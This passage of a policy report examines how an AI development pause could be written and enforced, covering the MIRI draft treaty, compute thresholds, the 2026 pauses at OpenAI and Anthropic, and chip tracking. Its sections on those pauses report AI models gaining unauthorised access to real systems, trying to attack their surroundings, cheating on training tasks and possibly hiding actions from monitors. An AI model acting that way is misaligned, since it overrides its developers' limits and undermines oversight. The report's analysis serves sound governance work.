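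Such a law would also reverse American policy since 1985, which has been to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted wherever possible. Export rules exempt this research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The exemption covers much academic research on training methods, but not research that a company keeps secret for commercial reasons. The present rules therefore place the fewest restrictions on the results that a publication review would be meant to hold back.

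Even if the courts allowed it, reviewers would have to decide what counts as a publication. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the later improvements had appeared only in the contest's online code collection. METR found that contestants often took ideas from papers and sometimes from social media posts. A rule limited to journals and conferences would miss many of these advances, while a rule covering every code change would overwhelm the reviewers.

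Licensing researchers would avoid some of these problems, because officials would approve each person once instead of approving every idea. The MIRI draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to building the most advanced models. Licensing 5,000 people seems manageable, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the draft puts the number with at least basic technical knowledge in the millions or tens of millions. A licence could easily control who works at a large company but would do little about amateurs. AI agents make this harder, because a person without much expertise can set one to work. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times in all, mostly to check what the agents were doing.

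Conditions on government grants are easier to impose, as the pauses on virus research showed, but in AI they would mainly affect universities. A law could also prohibit companies from spending their own money on the research. A company that evaded the ban would have to hide salaries and chip rentals, which are much harder to hide than ideas. The law would still have to define the forbidden research, but it could target projects and budgets instead of individual discoveries.

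### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI researchers published in November 2025, combines several of these methods with a compute cap. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, relied mainly on the cap. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the newer draft has fifteen articles and takes its opening commitment from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member countries promise not to develop superintelligence or allow anyone under their control to do so. They must also "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to stop others.

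The draft sets different rules for different amounts of training compute:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and approved methods only |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Prohibited |

Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these are open-weight models that no government can recall. The draft therefore tries to stop people from substantially improving these models.

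MIRI set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because methods will improve before any agreement takes effect. The 16-chip rule supports the thresholds by requiring anyone with more hardware to keep it in a monitored facility. According to the draft, 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming they use less precise numbers to calculate faster.

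The restrictions on research cover work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. The draft specifically mentions:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase its abilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train models outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds
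- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. Officials would monitor some of the restricted research and prohibit the rest. Countries would have to prevent the prohibited work and could not fund it, teach it, publish it or otherwise help anyone else do it. They would also have to set up a secure way for people to report prohibited discoveries they make by accident.

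An international technical body would interpret and update these categories. It would answer to an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, either of which could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change a threshold or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Officials could therefore respond quickly to a discovery, but either government could let a new restriction lapse by withholding approval, for instance because its own researchers were ahead in that area.

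The draft is vague about small advances. By its wording, a method that saves 2% of training compute would not be restricted, since the saving is not "dramatic". But under the accompanying notes, the ban must cover all research that might make models more efficient to train. Researchers could lawfully publish a hundred small improvements under the draft's wording, but might need permission to fix a bug under the notes. The notes also cover better methods for using inference compute, whereas the listed item on methods mentions only training.

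A separate provision handles small advances better by allowing training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only methods on an approved list, such as model designs, ways of preparing data and rules for adjusting parameters. An official doesn't have to predict whether a new method will matter, because the method is forbidden in these runs until someone adds it to the list. Splitting a large improvement into small ones doesn't avoid the need for approval. Muon, for example, could have spread through the speedrun, but nobody could have used it in a run of 10²³ FLOP without approval. Below 10²² FLOP, developers could use any method, subject to the ban on research.

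The draft concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but defends it partly on the grounds that ordinary progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. It adds that some discoveries, like the Transformer, bring years of progress at once with little warning, and that a completely different approach to AI might need much less compute than today's models. The argument about ordinary progress has the best evidence. The possibility of a different approach is harder to assess, but a cap on compute would offer little protection against it.

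Another objection is that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and decide what they may study. The draft acknowledges that some of its provisions could be abused in this way, but argues that the alternative is worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and at present that could be a handful of people at a private company. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who thinks it is distant or unlikely would be accepting real controls on science, possibly for decades, to prevent a speculative danger.

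Some readers may think the draft is too lenient because it allows the chips to exist. A country that left the agreement could quickly start a large training run. If the chips were destroyed, that country would first have to rebuild an industry, which would give everyone else much more time to respond. The draft rejects this option to preserve the benefits of existing AI systems, and acknowledges that the balance may be wrong.

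### Whether a ban has to catch every step

A ban could miss many small advances and still be useful. Suppose efficiency triples each year through many steps of equal size, and a ban prevents three-quarters of them. Efficiency would then grow by a factor of 3^(1/4), or about 1.3, each year. Better methods would take 8.4 years instead of 2.1 to offset a tenfold cut in the compute cap. If a few innovations account for most of the gains, as Gundlach and colleagues concluded, the delay depends on which innovations the ban prevents.

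Supporters of a ban can reasonably argue that it would stop a large share of the work without anyone inspecting every experiment. According to the draft, most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A ban would end their salaries for this work and stop experiments large enough for chip limits to prevent. It would also remove much of the prestige. The speedrun's rules, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, invite record holders to publish their results and "vacuum up all the clout". Fewer people would want to compete if publishing a record could get them prosecuted.

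Two earlier efforts to redirect scientists, which the draft cites as precedents, offer some encouragement. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, including a ban on some especially dangerous experiments. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre gave former weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Neither group was giving up profits close to those AI companies expect, so a similar programme for AI researchers would probably cost far more and need legal penalties.

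Ending open publication might slow progress the most. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to ideas that contestants took directly from existing papers and software, and a 1.6-fold gain to ideas they invented. Prime Intellect found that its agents needed new records from human contestants to keep improving. If everyone had to rediscover what others already knew, small gains would accumulate much more slowly.

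A ban would have less effect on AI agents, which need no salary or prestige. METR found that agents had contributed to four of the 77 speedrun records and rated all four contributions shallow or moderate. But work of that kind produced most of the speedrun's gains. Prime Intellect's agents used models from spring 2026, and newer models may rely less on human ideas. Companies would also still have some lawful reasons to improve their methods. If they are still allowed to run existing models, their engineers will look for faster ways to do the calculations, and some of those will speed up training too.

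A drafter could therefore leave small experiments alone and concentrate on paid research programmes, publication and the methods allowed in larger runs. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests similarly did not ban underground explosions, partly because inspectors couldn't detect them. But if the improvements from small experiments continued at 1.6-fold a year, then after about ten years an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP could produce a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether.

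## Limits based on abilities, activities or companies

A compute cap counts only operations, so it weakens as methods improve. A drafter could instead restrict models with certain abilities, particular kinds of work, or everything certain companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their own research several times in 2026, which provides some experience to draw on.

### What a model can do

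An ability-based limit applies once a model can do something dangerous, however little compute its training took. Leading developers already have such thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and the highest level it has applied to hacking is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

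- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company decided to place GPT-6 Astra at this level, the first of its models placed there. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have contained some of the answers, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found a way to run commands on a computer whose browser had opened a single file.

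All these tests needed a working model. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and on 1 September that Astra had reached it. By then the company could still lock the model away, but its researchers had already built it and knew how to build another. The growth limit that NIH set for the Wuhan virus project had the same weakness. The rating also did not stop Astra's release. It required stronger safeguards, which OpenAI declared sufficient in the same announcement.

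Testing during training would give an earlier answer. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about an early version of the policy, reports that OpenAI planned to test at least every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute includes better methods, so a more efficient way of training would bring the next test forward. But a doubling leaves a wide gap. If testers return each time effective compute has grown by a factor of k, the share of a training run that can pass between the last two tests is

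1 − 1/k

If a model is tested each time its training compute doubles (k = 2), it could become dangerous just after the test at the halfway point, and nobody would know until the end of the run. Testing at every 10% increase would cut that gap to 9% of the run, but it would take 24 tests for each tenfold growth in compute instead of three or four. Each test also takes a lot of work, because the testers first train the model further to bring out the dangerous ability.

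Legal duties can apply even later, when a model is released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, covers models released outside the company, but covers models used internally only in some cases.

A rule could avoid much of the timing problem by making permission to train the next model depend on the abilities of the current one. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports a proposal along these lines by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want a limit on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. The limit would rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to prove that it had adequate protections before moving up a level. This works only if a single training run can't jump several levels.

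The article's Chinese edition adds that OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average prediction error per token)

A model that gives equal probability to ten possible next tokens has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Developers can track this number throughout pre-training, long before they could run a serious hacking test. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their models hard to compare. Perplexity would also miss much of the benefit of reinforcement learning and inference compute, which can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text.

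An ability threshold can also be in the wrong place. Astra had no part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model as Critical, so a ban that began at the Critical level would not have covered the models responsible. Astra may be safer in some respects than the model before it. OpenAI simulated the conditions of the break-in and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These are the company's own tests, modelled on one incident, so Astra might behave worse elsewhere. But they illustrate that an ability threshold does not measure how a model tends to use its abilities.

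Both companies nevertheless favour ability-based rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory "capability-based" national regulation. Amodei has considered a legal limit on the compute that companies use to improve AI, but he would rather prohibit them from training or deploying models beyond a certain ability without adequate safeguards. Ability-based rules cover a dangerous model even if a new method let its developer train it with little compute. However, somebody still has to test the model, and a small developer may not know what its model can do. The rules also don't prohibit research into the method itself.

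### What a developer is doing

A law could instead name a kind of work, such as reinforcement learning or letting AI agents run code, and require companies to stop it. Officials would know before the work began whether the rule applied. Most of the pauses in 2026 took this form.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped after the July break-in. OpenAI immediately halted research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed each job before deciding whether it could resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI itself decided what to stop and set the conditions for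 restarting, mainly better isolation from the internet and closer monitoring.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Under a compute limit, the smaller runs would have restarted first. OpenAI was presumably deciding based on whether each run had a secure environment, which has little to do with the run's size.

The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again.

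OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause lasted 11 days, so it began about five days before the public heard of it. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this by late October.

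Anthropic paused a narrower set of activities after discovering in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring) on unreleased models for several weeks. It also paused outside tests of these models' hacking ability and briefly paused its own tests. During the pause, Anthropic built a program to detect models trying to escape, and it resumed most of the training once the program was running. Some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better detector at the end of August, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported.

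*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a blog post about these events, points out that each company paused only the parts of its process that it could not trust, while models that had already finished training continued towards release. Campaigners for a pause want a much broader and longer one.

An earlier Anthropic measure came closer to regulating methods. In April the company was producing new training environments faster than it could check them, so it froze all changes to them for about a month. It found problems in more than 10%, including tasks that a model could cheat on, and required staff to have each repaired environment certified again before using it. The MIRI draft's list of approved methods for larger runs would work similarly. But Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use. Government inspectors would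 probably make the same mistake, with less knowledge of the systems and less cooperation from the people who built them.

The most recent pause comes closest to being limited to large-scale training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident caused the delay. The company wanted better alignment and better protection against model theft before it began, and it may wait longer if it is not satisfied in January.

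Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all. This is consistent with the growth rates given earlier, which imply that effective compute would normally grow by about 32% in six weeks, and by about 13% from better methods alone.

Developers can often get around a rule against a particular activity by reaching the same ability another way. If a law stopped reinforcement learning, a company could train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, and if it stopped pre-training, the company could do more reinforcement learning. A general ban on "higher-risk" training would be harder to sidestep, but an official would have to decide which training counts as higher-risk.

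Amodei has proposed an activity rule that would directly slow the improvement of methods. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, initially for about 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. Regulators could extend the wait, and safety research would get limited exceptions. He would also bar companies from using any new model for capability research in the first 14 days after training. If a company produced a much better model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep the newest one out of this research for a third to half of the time. Inspectors would have to check which model did the work, but not whether each idea was dangerous. Companies could still use the previous model, so the rule would slow the feedback loop between AI and AI research without stopping it.

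### Who is doing the work

A company-based limit regulates AI research throughout any company that meets a legal test, such as one based on revenue, research spending or total computing power. Officials can usually apply the test in advance, using the company's accounts and contracts.

The argument for limits on whole companies is that much of the danger comes from how a company works, which inspecting one finished model may not reveal. The July break-in supports this argument. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a group that campaigns about OpenAI's governance, notes that several models acted together and that the trouble had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training them. A company-wide rule could cover unreleased models, small experiments and AI systems doing research, even if none of them crossed a threshold of its own.

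For the same reason, a company-based limit could reach work on better algorithms inside the largest firms. Officials could limit the total compute a company uses for experiments, or the number of people it assigns to making training more efficient, without having to decide whether a 2% improvement is dangerous. Companies already count staff by the type of work they do. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and in November it was moving more than 100 other employees to safety-related work.

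But small groups would remain free to improve methods. The contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, like most universities and start-ups, would fall below any plausible size threshold. This matters less at first, when only large companies can afford to turn a good method into a very capable model, but more each year as such training gets cheaper.

Large companies could also avoid the law by paying a smaller firm to do the research, so the law would need to cover subsidiaries and contractors. Even companies acting in good faith depend on outsiders. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in a testing environment run by another organisation, which had mistakenly left it connected to the internet.

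Amodei wants new federal rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide which companies those are. SB 53 already applies its stricter duties only to companies that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue test. A pause could do the same, so that a large retailer with a harmless forecasting model would not have to stop work on it. A test of size only identifies the companies, so the law would still have to specify what they must stop doing.

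### From voluntary pauses to a binding one

Companies showed in 2026 that they can stop a specific kind of AI work at short notice, keep other research going, and restart later, which answers one practical objection to a pause. But OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. It also said that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day he announced the delay, though a favourable broker's report and the company's inclusion in a major share index may explain the rise.

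We can learn much less from these pauses about whether companies would obey a ban, because each company chose what to stop and decided when it had done enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees this as a sensible model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than imposing a fixed delay. The article also warns that market pressure will influence how long such efforts last. A company that stops work to fix its own security wants the fix to succeed, but one that stops because of a law it disagrees with will look for work that the wording allows.

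Companies can also change their own rules. OpenAI announced during its August pause that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, and the people behind the new version thought that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

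GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes what replaced them. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It also publishes a report on risks every three to six months. If its models become able to automate AI research to a specified degree, the company promises to pursue the relevant goals. A drafter might have hoped for a firmer promise there, because that ability could speed up the search for better methods more than any other ability could.

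Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after dropping the pledge, so a company may pause without having promised to. But its competitors and the public could not have counted on that delay. The company's concern about competitors is also a good argument for a law that binds all companies. Amodei now says that only legislation can ensure widespread compliance. An agreement between the companies might be illegal, because competition authorities could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

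Such a law could combine several triggers. For example, it could apply to large companies, stop named activities, and use ability tests to decide when work may resume. The table compares these triggers with a limit on training compute.

| Trigger | What officials measure | When they know the answer | Effect on better methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations in a training run | Before training | Little direct effect; permitted models keep improving | The limit weakens as efficiency rises |
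| Ability | Performance on tests of dangerous tasks | During or after training, unless an earlier model's results decide | Covers dangerous models made by cheap methods, but not the research behind them | The model may exist before anyone knows it is dangerous |
| Activity | The kind of work under way | Before the work starts | Can restrict named research, or the use of AI to do it | Developers can switch to a permitted activity |
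| Company | Revenue, research spending or total computing power | Usually in advance, from accounts and contracts | Can restrict all such research inside large firms | Small groups remain free, and the law must still say what to stop |

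## Checking that a pause is kept

Inspectors who enforce a limit on training need to know where the AI chips are, what the chips are doing and how many operations each training run has used. They also need to detect a violation early enough to stop it. Governments could already do some of this for the largest data centres, but many of the proposed methods aren't ready to use, and hidden chips become much harder to find as the limit falls.

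### Where the chips are

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies supply the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A registry could give each chip a number and record its transfers from the factory to the data centre, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such a registry as feasible in the near term. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories that make these chips.

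Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million appeared to belong to Chinese companies, and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips would add to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves them out of its estimate for China.

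An inspector also can't tell from an owner's name which building a chip is in. Epoch AI looks for the buildings separately, using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026, the list had grown to 86 sites with an estimated 44%, according to *AI data centers*. Epoch AI has no legal power to demand records, so a government that could require owners to declare their chips should find many more.

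Satellites are best at finding data centres that use at least 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. These need large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place beside a fairly small building. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records have a similar weakness, because other businesses also use steady power day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner is hiding it.

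### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they can visit it, install cameras and monitor its equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes three places to collect technical evidence: inside the chips, on the network cables between them, and at sensors that measure signals such as power use. Security features inside the chips would reveal the most, but owners might have to replace chips that lack them. Inspectors could add the cable monitors and sensors to existing data centres.

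Power measurements have recently shown promise for detecting training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip most AI developers use, while it was idle, training or doing inference. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the idle and inference periods, so that it would flag any unfamiliar pattern. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

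An inspector using this method would need complete recordings of the permitted work, but not examples of every possible disguise. When the recordings omitted idle periods, the model raised an alarm during 99.97% of them. False alarms could be a serious problem in a large data centre. If inspectors checked a million chips once an hour and 0.1% of the checks produced a false alarm, they would have 1,000 alarms an hour to investigate.

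The current also can't show how large a training run is, since a chip may behave much the same in a small permitted run as in a huge forbidden one. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it includes inference. The model has to write answers before it can learn from their scores.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, using equipment outside the chips. Inspectors could then compare this record with the owner's account of the work. But someone would still have to decide which work the law allows and whether the declared work complies.

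Another approach is to make forbidden training impractical. Chips in a large training run must exchange a lot of data quickly, but small groups of chips can answer users' questions separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore allows inspectors to limit the speed of connections between chips. Researchers have also proposed chips that count their own operations and stop at a fixed total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that such on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no working prototypes.

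### How much training took place

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early proposal for measuring training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the parameters held in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep records of every training run. An inspector could later retrieve the saved copies and ask the developer to prove which run had produced them. A developer who had trained a model secretly would have to explain parameters that didn't match any declared run. Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips.

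The design would let developers keep their models and data confidential, and it would not affect consumer devices. But it depends on a reliable way to prove that a particular run produced a particular model, which Shavit described as an unsolved technical problem. Inspectors could also repeat some of the declared work and compare the results, allowing for the small differences that occur even when developers report their runs honestly.

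Cloud companies' records would be simpler to use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the companies that own the chips can check what their customers report. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that each cloud company calculate every customer's total compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they were used. The companies would report these totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, or to approved auditors. They would also need to share information with each other, since a customer can use several cloud companies.

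Twice-yearly reports would be too slow for a pause, though they might suit export controls. A customer with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, long before the next report. The calculation also includes inference, so it gives only an upper limit on training. A company that uses a model to answer millions of questions could have a very high total without training anything.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 review, considers it likely that countries could verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to do so very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries being monitored. But it finds that the vast majority of the methods it examines need years of research and development first. The projects it says must start early include secure chips, shared trusted data centres and tracking existing chips.

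### Stopping a violation in time

A larger cluster leaves less time to respond. The 29-day run on 10,000 H100s would take about three days on 100,000. If inspectors discover the run only after it has finished, a fine or a raid won't undo the training, and the developer may already have copied the model.

Inspectors already in the building can cut the power. *How to Catch a GPU* treats complete shutdown as the last resort for monitored sites, and shutdown works even when nobody can tell exactly what the chips are doing. An undeclared site is harder because inspectors first have to get in. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can inspect any site in a member country at short notice and the country can't refuse, but no country has ever requested such an inspection.

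Most proposals cover detecting violations in much more detail than responding to them. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only detection, not what penalty would deter a government or company. The rules of a pause could set some of the response in advance. For example, they could require a data centre to suspend a suspicious run automatically while inspectors investigate, although each false alarm would interrupt lawful work.

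### How the burden grows as the limit falls

The table shows what inspectors would face if they had to monitor every cluster above a certain size. It counts computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The last column shows how many clusters of that size someone could build from a million untraced chips.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Power needed | Places to check | Possible owners | Chips to watch | Possible hidden clusters |
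|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | About 25 known sites in June 2026 | About 10 companies | About 7 million at the known sites | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres | Anyone with about $30 million for chips | Probably most of the world's stock | 1,000 |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Potentially millions of ordinary buildings | Anyone with about $480,000 for chips | Nearly the whole stock of about 20 million | 62,500 |

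The figures for the largest clusters come from site estimates that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Its list was incomplete, so there were probably more than 25 such sites, but a modest team of inspectors could still cover them. The figures for the two smaller sizes are based on the data-centre estimates in *How to Catch a GPU* and the earlier price of $30,000 per H100.

Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and use roughly as much electricity as two home car chargers. A university department or a medium-sized business could own them for ordinary reasons. Newer chips need even less space. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so seven would reach the same limit.

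The limit must fall towards this level as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a limit that starts at 100,000 H100s must fall to 1,000 after about four years, and to 16 after about eight, to keep the strongest permitted model equally capable. After that, it would have to cover equipment that most verification proposals exclude, such as powerful gaming computers. The MIRI draft's limit starts at 16, so it would have to cover such equipment much sooner if the draft's restrictions on research failed.

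A low limit also affects companies that have nothing to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to other work. Meta and Google, for example, use a lot of it to choose which ads and posts people see. Inspectors would have to understand this work well enough to tell it from forbidden training.

Some parts of enforcement work better. Inspectors can monitor the chips in a known data centre at almost any limit, though the cost rises with the number of sites. If a registry tracks every new chip, the hidden stock stops growing. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore treats the search for hidden chips mainly as a problem for the start of an agreement. The longer governments wait to build a registry, the larger the hidden stock might be when a pause begins.

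### What chip smuggling shows

American controls on chip exports to China are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. The United States tries to keep a small, valuable product from certain buyers, and smugglers can make a lot of money by evading the rules.

The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced one of the larger smuggling cases on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse the owner of a computer company of using false paperwork to send restricted servers to China. According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, the shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. A court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

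One order in the case was for 27 H100 servers and cost about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers, or about 8,500 H100s if each server held eight. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft allows, in about three and a half days. A cluster of that size would also be slightly too small for satellites to find reliably. The arrest came about two years after the shipments, which would be far too late to prevent a forbidden training run.

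Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled, because prosecutions reveal only the cases that investigators find. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro with diverting chips worth billions of dollars, and he pleaded not guilty. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites a senator's office as saying that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

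Some buyers may resell or lease out chips they bought legally. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A registry that recorded only the first buyer would not show these transfers.

Punishments vary widely. The defendant in the $300 million case could face 20 years or more in prison if convicted on every charge. In another chip-export case, a court sentenced a Chinese citizen to one year and one day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

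Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are difficult to use on a large scale. In *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Maruccia quotes a company spokesman who said that data centres are complex and that Nvidia doesn't support or repair restricted products. This would make a large secret cluster less reliable and more expensive, but it would be a much smaller obstacle for somebody who needed only two servers.

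The export controls may also be harder to enforce than a joint pause would be. China has little reason to help the United States keep chips out, but it would have agreed to a joint pause and might want it to work. American policy has been inconsistent too. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that in December 2025 the Justice Department announced a major smuggling case on the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell its advanced H200 chips to China.

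Congress has responded with the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to help officials learn when chips move to an unauthorised place or user. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Its supporters say it requires location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the committee's version does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch, and accepts some existing business practices instead.

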